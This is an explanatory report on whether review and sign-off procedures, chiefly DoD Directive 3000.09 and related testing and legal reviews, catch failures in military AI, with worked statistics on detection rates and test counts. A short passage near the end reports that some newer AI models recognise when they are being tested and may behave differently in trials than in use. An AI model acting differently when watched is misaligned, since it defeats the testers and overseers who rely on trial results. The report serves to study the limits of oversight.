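# How Effective Review and Sign-Off Procedures Are at Catching Failures in Military AI Systems

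## What review and sign-off does a military AI system go through?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer aircraft, list possible targets and, in a few weapons, choose what to strike. Officials review such a system and sign off on it before it reaches a unit. Review means any examination of a system, or of documents about it, that can lead to approval, changes or refusal. Sign-off is a named official's formal acceptance of the system for development, fielding or use. The official who signs usually has not tested the system, and instead receives a documentation package of test reports, risk assessments, legal opinions and other papers written by others.

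Review and sign-off are meant to stop serious failures, meaning those that wrongly kill or injure people, hit the wrong target or defeat the mission. An official can sign without knowing either the review's detection rate or the system's demonstrated reliability. The detection rate, which is one way to judge a review, is the share of faulty systems (or of faults) that it catches. Demonstrated reliability is the success rate that trials under stated conditions support, with a stated level of confidence. For example, trials might support a hit rate of at least 90 percent on parked trucks in daylight, with 95 percent confidence.

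The United States publishes fairly detailed rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed, and criticized the lack of major change. The directive covers both machine-learning systems and older automated weapons, and a few of its provisions apply only to AI. It sets out duties but does not show how they are carried out in practice. As late as 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the top-level review that is the directive's main requirement.

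### Sorting the weapon

A hypothetical weapon makes the rules easier to follow. Suppose the U.S. Army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A contractor trains an image-recognition model on pictures of one type of mobile missile launcher. A soldier draws a square ten kilometers on a side on a map, sets a forty-minute limit and launches the munition. It then searches the area and attacks whatever its model classifies as a launcher, without further human input.

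Somebody first has to classify the weapon, because the review route depends on its classification. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. It is still autonomous if the operator can abort an attack, but it is then called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. The munition that hunts for any launcher of a given type is therefore autonomous. The same airframe with much the same software would be semi-autonomous if the soldier instead pointed at one launcher on a screen and the munition homed in on it.

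That matters because semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons. There are four exempt categories:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
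- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing only at materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The second category fits older automated defenses such as a ship's radar-directed gun. None of the four fits a munition that goes out to search for targets. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals of the acquisition system. The Pentagon's acquisition chief must also ensure that programs document why they qualify for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon's first sign-off may therefore be a short paper on why it is exempt from the senior review. A program unsure whether it needs that review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials from across the Pentagon, but the directive does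 not require it to.

### Two approvals

The invented munition needs the senior review twice, and the officials must verify different things each time. The first review comes before formal development, which starts at "Milestone B" (the decision to begin full engineering work) for a major program and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. The second comes before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests and exercises.

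| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Trials have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
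| Limits on each attack | The design keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or goes back to the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | Design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
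| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess reliability under such conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, and adequate training exists |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
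| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

At the first approval, officials have little to review except drawings and plans, so they are mostly judging intentions. The Army submits the request to the under secretary for policy, and the working group supports the three officials who decide. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. If the Army asks, the group also helps it identify problems that the review may raise and advises on how to deal with them. Testers are therefore part of the group, but the decision is made by the three officials, who are very busy. Under the directive's flow chart, the Army may not develop or field the system if they do not approve it.

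### The evidence in the package

Most of the documentation package comes from work done between the two approvals. The developer carries out or commissions developmental testing to find faults while the system is still being built. The contractor might fly the munition against mock launchers, feed it thousands of recorded images, and log each launcher it misses and each truck it mistakes for one. Part of this is verification, which checks the system against its specification. If the specification calls for recognizing a launcher from two kilometers on nine passes out of ten, engineers measure how often the system does so. Validation checks whether the specification fits the real task. Recognizing launchers in the open on nine passes out of ten may be of little use if crews park them under nets.

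The under secretary for research and engineering oversees this testing and evaluates it for the risk of failures. Safety engineers also keep a list of hazards under Military Standard 882E and rank each by severity and probability. The worse the risk that remains, the more senior the official who must accept it in writing. A program manager can accept a modest risk, while the most serious risks go to the service's top acquisition official.

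For AI, the Department of Defense also requires testers to analyze unanticipated emergent behavior, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data, and check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". Whoever writes those requirements therefore largely decides what counts as robust, and a munition that fails in snow can still pass if the requirements don't mention snow.

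In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon under conditions close to combat, ideally against people who hide, jam and set out decoys. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan and evaluate the results for major programs and others that the Pentagon designates. The Director's office is independent of the programs, and the latest Pentagon budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cheap munition might well fall outside the office's oversight, but it must still be tested, and the Army's own testers would then plan and judge the trials.

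In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews under its own directives. For an Army weapon, military lawyers under the Judge Advocate General write the opinion, coordinating with the Pentagon's general counsel when the weapon undergoes senior review.

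Among other things, the lawyers must decide whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military objective, as the law of war requires. For an artillery shell that depends largely on accuracy, but for the loitering munition it also depends on how often the model mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, which the lawyers can learn only from the testers' report. If the tests were unrepresentative, the legal opinion will contain the same error. The approving officials may then treat the test report and the legal opinion as two independent assurances, even though the opinion relies on the report.

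### How good is good enough?

The directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and is robust enough to minimize failures. It does not specify a confidence percentage or a number of trials. The standard is supposed to rise with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

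Leaving numbers out means that two conscientious officials can read the same test report, apply different standards and both comply. There is a reasonable case for the omission, since no single figure would suit both a radar jammer and a missile. Figures may also exist in other documents, because the under secretary for research and engineering has the task of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

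The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as reducing risk as far as possible. Approving a weapon therefore means accepting some rate of error, even if nobody has written that rate down. Under the testing item for the second approval, tests must "assess" reliability but must "have demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Taken literally, this requires proof that the system can be fixed quickly but not proof that it is reliable, though officials can refuse a weapon whose assessment is poor.

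The munition can also reach troops without any of these approvals. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver, a decision to skip a required review. Human Rights Watch counts this among the directive's "significant loopholes". The argument for allowing waivers is that an enemy may field something new in the middle of a war, and waiting for three more signatures may lead to more deaths than it prevents. A waiver removes only the senior review. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, but senior people outside the program no longer have to verify that someone carried them out.

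Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, now requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of waivers. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

### When the weapon changes

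If the munition passes and a unit takes it abroad, commanders must use it in line with its testing and approval, and the Army has to monitor for changes that call for more tests. The weapon needs a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. This review also has two parts, one before development and one before fielding.

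It is hard to tell whether retraining has changed a machine-learning model "substantially." Suppose the enemy starts covering launchers with a new kind of netting, and the contractor retrains the model on new pictures over a weekend. The directive requires that such fast reprogramming be possible as a condition of approval. But retraining can also change how the model behaves on images that have nothing to do with netting. The directive gives no test for deciding whether the algorithm has changed substantially, and the people best placed to judge are those who want the update released.

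Changes that don't require a new senior review must still be checked. Testers must confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and, at the direction of the operational test office, examine each new or revised "operating state", which describes the system's status, such as searching, tracking or attacking. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need operational testing again. Basing tests on operating states suits conventional software, where a new behavior often comes with a new state. But a retrained neural network can begin to confuse buses with launchers without any change in its states or how it moves between them.

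### What the directive does not cover

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has the widest effect, because much military AI is software that helps people decide what to hit. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence and targeting and made a program of record in March 2026.

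In a strike, software might sort through satellite and drone images and propose a building, an officer might accept the proposal, and a guided missile might then fly to the coordinates. On the usual reading, the directive does not apply to the software because it is not a weapon. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, so it is exempt from senior review. The strike would therefore comply with the directive without approval from the three top officials, even though a model proposed the building.

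CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that officials apply the directive to the drone or missile even though the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands it. Its proposed definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The argument is sound, and the directive's current definition could arguably be read that way already. But the proposed definition would not cover the strike just described, because an officer clicks "accept". A House draft of the next defense act comes closer. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are a weaker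 requirement than a senior review, but sending every update of every targeting tool to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would probably leave them signing without reading.

Targeting software is still subject to the law of war and to the Department's general rules on buying and testing AI. The research group LawAI notes that the fiscal year 2026 act also requires a standard assessment framework for the AI models the Pentagon uses.

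### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so it is unclear from the text whether the revised review should be lighter or stricter. The update was due by September 3. It was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since. The January 2023 rules stay in force until a new text takes effect.

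Public statements have not always matched those rules. In June a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had made the same point about the 2012 version. A commander can satisfy the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then kills without further human approval, as with the hypothetical munition.

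The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the next defense act would write the review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. If the draft passed, a secretary of defense could no longer abolish the senior review by reissuing a directive.

### A toolkit and a British rulebook

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. The toolkit is voluntary and is meant for teams building any kind of AI, including the software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. A team works through questions about intended use, data, risks, testing and monitoring, with links to tools for each, and records its answers. These records can go into a documentation package, but the toolkit does not give any official the power to stop a project.

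Britain's Ministry of Defence issued binding rules for its own use of AI in November 2024. JSP 936, "Dependable AI in Defence", covers AI across the ministry, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and teams must assess ethical risks early and keep the assessment current. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British practice also relies on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain also has a treaty duty to conduct legal reviews of weapons. A British targeting tool would therefore need approval from a named person, while a comparable American tool falls outside the senior review, but the British approver would still be working largely from documents.

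### Three kinds of failure

How much documents can help such an approver depends on what goes wrong. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 lists causes of failure ranging from coding errors to decoys, and most fit into three categories.

One kind of failure is a fault inside the system. Suppose the munition's model mistakes fuel trucks for launchers because too many of its training pictures showed both on the same kind of road. Someone reading the review package can see this only if a tester triggered the error and recorded it. With ordinary software, an expert could ask for the code and look for the mistake. A trained network consists of millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so the reviewer depends on the trials. A careful reviewer can still notice missing evidence, such as a test report that doesn't count false detections.

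Another kind of failure is a mismatch between the system and its operators. A soldier may press "hold" believing that it cancels the attack, when it only pauses the search. Or the crew may come to accept whatever the display shows without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. The package will contain pictures of the controls and a training syllabus, but both can look fine even when there is a mismatch. Finding it requires watching soldiers use the munition, preferably when they are tired, so the reader can learn of it only from a report of operational testing. The reader can at least check who operated the munition in the trials. If the contractor's engineers did, the package contains almost no evidence about this kind of failure.

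The last is a difference between the test conditions and the conditions of use. For example, a system tested in a desert in spring may be sent with a unit to a snowy forest. Documents are most useful for catching this kind of problem, since anyone who compares the test plan with the deployment plan can see the gap without knowing how the model works. NSPM-11 distinguishes reliability, which is performance "under given conditions", from robustness, which extends to conditions outside the intended ones. This distinction helps in looking for the gap, because a long file on reliability may contain almost nothing on robustness. But comparing the plans reveals only differences that somebody has recorded. It would miss a decoy that the enemy builds after the approval, which is why the directive also requires monitoring once the weapon is in the field.

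## How much does a signature say about a system's reliability?

Like a medical screening test, a review can err in two ways, by approving a faulty system or by refusing a sound one. How much confidence an approval justifies depends on how often reviewers approve faulty systems, how often they approve sound ones, and what share of the systems they review are faulty. No military seems to have published such figures for its AI, so the ones in this example are invented.

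In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 systems for review, and 200 of them (20 percent) hide a serious fault. Reviewers approve 760 of the 800 sound systems (95 percent) and 140 of the 200 faulty ones (70 percent), so they catch 30 percent of the faulty systems. Of the 900 approved systems, 140 are faulty, so a signed system has about a 16 percent chance of a serious fault, compared with 20 percent before review. If the reviewers approved only 20 percent of the faulty systems, 40 of the 800 approved systems would be faulty, and the chance would fall to 5 percent.

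| Invented review | Sound systems approved | Faulty systems approved | Faulty share of approved systems | Faulty share of refused systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of faulty systems | 95% | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of faulty systems | 95% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 20% | No refusals |
| Refuses 30% at random | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |

The odds of a fault after approval equal the odds before the review multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for faulty systems to the approval rate for sound ones. If a review detects 30 percent of faulty systems and approves 95 percent of sound ones, that ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and approval lowers the odds of a fault only from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 5.4. When reviewers approve both kinds equally often, the ratio is 1 and the signature carries no information. This is true of a review that approves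 everything, and also of a panel that refuses three systems in ten without regard to quality, although such a panel would look strict from the outside.

Refusals can be informative even when approvals aren't. At a detection rate of 30 percent, a refusal raises the chance of a fault from 20 percent to 60. Such a review may be worth holding for its refusals, but their value doesn't support a program's claim that the signature proves quality.

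How much a signature shows about reliability also depends on how often developers submit faulty systems. If half of the submitted systems were faulty, a system approved at a 30 percent detection rate would still have a 42 percent chance of a fault. If only 2 percent were faulty, that chance would be about 1.5 percent, mostly because the developers had submitted so few faulty systems. In that second case, for every 1,000 systems submitted, the panel would refuse 49 sound ones to stop 6 faulty ones. People who want faster fielding can reasonably cite these figures, since troops are waiting for each of those 49 systems. Those who favor strict review can reply that nobody knows the share of faulty systems in advance, and that developers may submit better work because they expect a review.

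### Adding a second panel

A common response to a weak review is to add another. If a second panel had the same approval rates and made its mistakes independently, it would approve 98 of the remaining 140 faulty systems and 722 of the 760 sound ones, and the chance that an approved system is faulty would drop to 12 percent. Five such panels in total would lower it to about 5 percent, the same as a single panel that catches 80 percent of faulty systems. But the five panels would refuse 181 sound systems, while the single better panel would refuse 40.

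Panels that read the same documentation package are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose the test report shows the fault in half of the 200 faulty systems, and any panel catches 60 percent of these. The report omits the fault in the other half, so no panel catches it. The average detection rate is still 30 percent, but a second panel now leaves 116 faulty systems among 838 approvals, just under 14 percent, and further panels can never reduce the number of faulty systems below 100. From the fourth panel on, the chance that an approved system is faulty rises slightly, because each new panel refuses a larger share of the sound systems than of the faulty ones.

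Experiments on software support the same conclusion, though they concern programs rather than panels. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and let the versions vote, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

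Part of the explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one version of a program fails on an input, the input is probably a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams had no contact. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence that using several versions can bring some gain over using one.

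Review panels struggle to catch faults that the review package doesn't mention. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they bring different evidence, for instance by watching soldiers use the weapon or by running its model on pictures that the contractor has never seen.

### How many trials does a claim need?

Measuring demonstrated reliability requires running the system and counting successes, so a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault isn't a reliability figure.

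Take the hypothetical loitering munition again, and call its true chance of success on one launch R. If launches are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. Testers want to rule out a munition whose reliability is R or worse. They therefore pick n large enough that such a munition would get through without a failure no more than 1 − C of the time, where C is the confidence level. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms of both sides gives

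n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, launches without a failure, which rounds up to 299. For 99.9 percent reliability, the number is 2,995, which the open-source statistics package `reliability` also gives. At 95 percent confidence, the required number of launches is about three divided by the failure rate that the testers want to rule out.

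Allowing a single failure considerably raises the number of tests required, because an unreliable munition can then pass with either no failures or exactly one. To keep the combined chance to no more than 5 percent, the testers need the smallest n for which R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1) is no more than 0.05.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
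| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These counts assume the testers fixed the plan beforehand. Suppose instead they plan 299 launches, see one failure and continue to 473. A munition with a reliability of exactly 99 percent would pass under this rule about 7.6 percent of the time, so the report should not claim 95 percent confidence. An approving official can check for this by comparing the test plan with the number of launches in the report.

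Small trials support weaker claims about reliability than people tend to assume. Twenty launches without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that a munition works at least 86 percent of the time.

Requiring a test with no failures can also lead officials to reject a good munition. A munition that works 99.5 percent of the time, which exceeds a 99 percent requirement, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 launches without a failure. Statisticians call the risk of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Reducing both risks takes more launches, and each launch may destroy a munition. Officials who accept a smaller test to field a weapon sooner may therefore be making a defensible tradeoff, provided that the package states how weak the resulting claim is.

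### Very high reliability

Some systems need to be far more than 99.9 percent reliable. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that meets it has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a firm conclusion.

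Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993 by a different route. They calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for t0 hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another t hours is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and only about a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000. The observer would have to watch about a billion hours without a failure to expect a billion more.

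Both pairs of authors found that extrapolating from the way software improves as engineers fix it runs into diminishing returns, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. A bad repair can also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini report that testers of a command and control system had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault keeping a program from the airliner-type target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

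These results come from conventional software, and they don't mean that testing military AI is futile. Trials can establish a hit rate of 90 or 99 percent. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a crew from the enemy also makes the system more likely to fail. It is harder to test for rare and terrible errors, such as attacks on friendly troops, in systems that an army uses very often. If one munition launch in 1,000 ends in such an attack, 10,000 launches will lead to about ten attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 launches without any such attack.

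Simulation can supply very large numbers of trials cheaply, and it has become much more practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but they noted that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides whether each simulated answer was right. They also complained that people had cited them for fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never proposed. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

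### Evidence from outside the trials

The counts so far leave out what engineers know before the first trial, which makes them too pessimistic if, for example, the design is simple and its developer has a good record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to include such knowledge while guarding against wishful thinking. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that developers have met their own safety goal. The calculation then uses whichever set of detailed beliefs consistent with that statement is least favorable to the system.

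They applied this to self-driving cars. By the standard method, showing with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident of this, it takes 476 million, considerably more than the standard method requires. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. The standard kind limits how often a bad system would pass, while the other is a probability that this particular system is good.)

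The same formula shows how many test launches a signature can replace. In the example of 1,000 invented systems, four in five are sound before any review. If a sound system fails no more than once in 1,000 launches and a faulty one fails at least once in 100, then without a review, 173 launches without a failure would be enough to make an official 95 percent sure that a given system is sound. After approval by reviewers who catch 30 percent of faulty systems, the official needs 139, or 34 fewer. After approval by reviewers who catch 80 percent, the official is 95 percent sure without any launches.

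That is roughly the best case for replacing some testing with design evidence and careful review, which could save months and many munitions. But it depends on knowing the detection rate. An official who skips the trials because they believe the rate is 80 percent, when it is actually 30 percent, fields a system with a 16 percent chance of a serious fault. The calculation also assumes that trials and reviewers miss different faults. If both overlook snow, the review won't catch the snow-related faults that the trials missed.

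A developer's record of success is weaker evidence of a new system's reliability than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, under similar assumptions of initial ignorance, a developer that has succeeded in all n of its projects has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding in the next. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still about 8 percent, even assuming that the new system resembles the old ones. Confident estimates can also be badly wrong, as were NASA managers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. A mathematical proof can justify stronger beliefs, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

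Evidence about a system's design seems most persuasive when it concerns a simple part that can prevent harm by itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could rest largely on a conventional safety subsystem that stops the car. A munition that searches for targets might have a timer and a map boundary, written in ordinary code, that end the search after forty minutes or when the munition leaves the chosen square. Engineers could verify these far more thoroughly than an image-recognition model, but neither would stop an attack on a fuel truck inside the square.

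### Why these figures flatter AI

All the trial counts above assume independent launches of one unchanging system, under conditions that match its eventual use. Machine learning makes each of these assumptions less likely to hold, and the presence of an enemy makes them less likely still. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Among other reasons, it cites their sensitivity to small changes in input and how quickly developers change them, and it warns that these weaken general conclusions drawn from particular test results.

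Independence is the easiest assumption to check. Suppose testers launch the munition 300 times, in 30 groups of ten, keeping the weather, terrain and arrangement of targets the same within each group. If the ten launches in a group nearly always succeed or fail together, the testers have only about 30 independent results. Thirty successes support a reliability of 90 percent, whereas 300 independent successes would support 99 percent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this problem for nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They found that assuming independence is harmless in some cases and makes claims too optimistic in others. In some scenarios, a record with no failures even supports less confidence than one with a few, roughly because strongly correlated trials would also produce a long run of successes.

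Trials also need to resemble combat, and test plans may not specify how closely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test data for AI must be complete and representative of the environment where the system will operate. It adds that with many current test methods, it is unclear when testers should stop, and sometimes even when they should reject a system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tries to address part of this problem by requiring operational testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see and to include examples unlike the training data. That prevents a contractor from training a model to pass the test, but testers still have to guess what combat will look like.

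The enemy will try to change the conditions that testers assumed. Suppose a munition fails only when it meets a certain kind of decoy, and one launcher in 200 has such a decoy beside it. The munition is then 99.5 percent reliable, and testers who sample conditions faithfully could easily certify it at 99 percent. If the enemy notices the weakness and puts decoys next to half of its launchers, reliability drops to 50 percent, although the munition has not changed. Bad weather, by contrast, does not become more common because it has caused an aircraft to crash. The enemy's ability to exploit a weakness in this way is probably the most important difference between weapons and the civil systems for which engineers developed these methods.

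How testers record failures also matters. A munition that overlooks a launcher and one that dives on a fuel truck have both failed, but the consequences differ. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined logs that record only whether a self-driving car's safety monitor was right or wrong, without the type of error. They show that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Some errors are also hard to label. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, because nobody knows for certain whether the car needed to brake. Testers would face the same problem whenever a munition broke off an attack.

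Updates may be the most awkward problem for sign-off. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that trials support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that testers ran. Earlier results can still count, but only if there is very strong confidence that the new version is no worse. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has driven the 69 million miles that its first version needed, and the company then updates it. With 99 percent confidence that the update is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. With 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. After retraining a neural network over a weekend, engineers could well have confidence closer to 80 percent than to 99. The Pentagon's manual calls for testers to evaluate the effects of model updates and drift, but it does not set a number of new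 trials.

Test results are a weaker guide to reliability when the system is an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own tools and sources and often keeping a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight. For example, each step of an agent's work depends on the last, so a small early variation can change the whole result, and testers can't treat the steps as separate trials.

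Memory is a particular difficulty because it can change how an agent behaves after testing. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of shipping across several watches and passes on its own inferences along with its observations. After some weeks it may behave differently from the agent that testers examined, but nothing triggers a new test because nobody has changed its software. Erasing the memory would restore the tested system but remove much of its value. Richard and colleagues analyze testing methods and do not measure how often fielded agents fail, but their argument is hard to dismiss. The Pentagon's operational testing manual offers little help because it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature.

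Some recent models also produce text during a test identifying it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported this of newer Claude models in October 2026. Such models may therefore behave differently in trials than in use.

Richard and colleagues think that if testing methods mature, testers can still support narrow claims about an agent, such as how it behaves within a bounded mission or how much its results vary from run to run. They also suggest that test evidence should expire, so that a signature would lapse after a set time or a set amount of accumulated memory unless new tests renewed it.

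### How to measure a review

Much of the argument in this section depends on detection rates, which hardly anyone measures. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers don't even collect figures on how often a property they had "proved" turns out to be false. The three main ways to find out how well a review works are each biased in a characteristic way.

An organization can measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by planting known defects in documentation packages, such as a test report that omits false detections, and counting how many they catch. Including some clean packages also shows how often reviewers refuse sound systems. But planted faults are limited to those someone thought of, and they are probably easier to find than real ones. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones. If real faults are equally easy to find, there were 10 and 4 remain.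 If they are half as easy to find, there were 20 and 14 remain. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual.

The formula for trials also applies to reviews. A panel would have to catch 29 out of 29 faults of a certain kind to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it catches at least 90 percent of them. The Pentagon's senior reviewers are unlikely to assess that many real weapons for years, so this much evidence would have to come from exercises.

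Controlled comparisons come closest to showing what the review itself achieves. They randomly assign similar systems to different kinds of review, or to review or no review, and count later failures. Serious failures are rare, however, so researchers often count something easier, such as completed forms, which may have little to do with safety. Even in the generous invented example, where either 16 or 5 percent of approved systems are faulty and every fault eventually appears, a comparison would need roughly 125 approved systems on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No military approves that many AI weapons, and few commanders would let chance decide which ones get reviewed. Comparisons without random assignment are biased against strict review, and can even make it look as if it causes failures, because officials send the riskiest systems to the strictest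 review.

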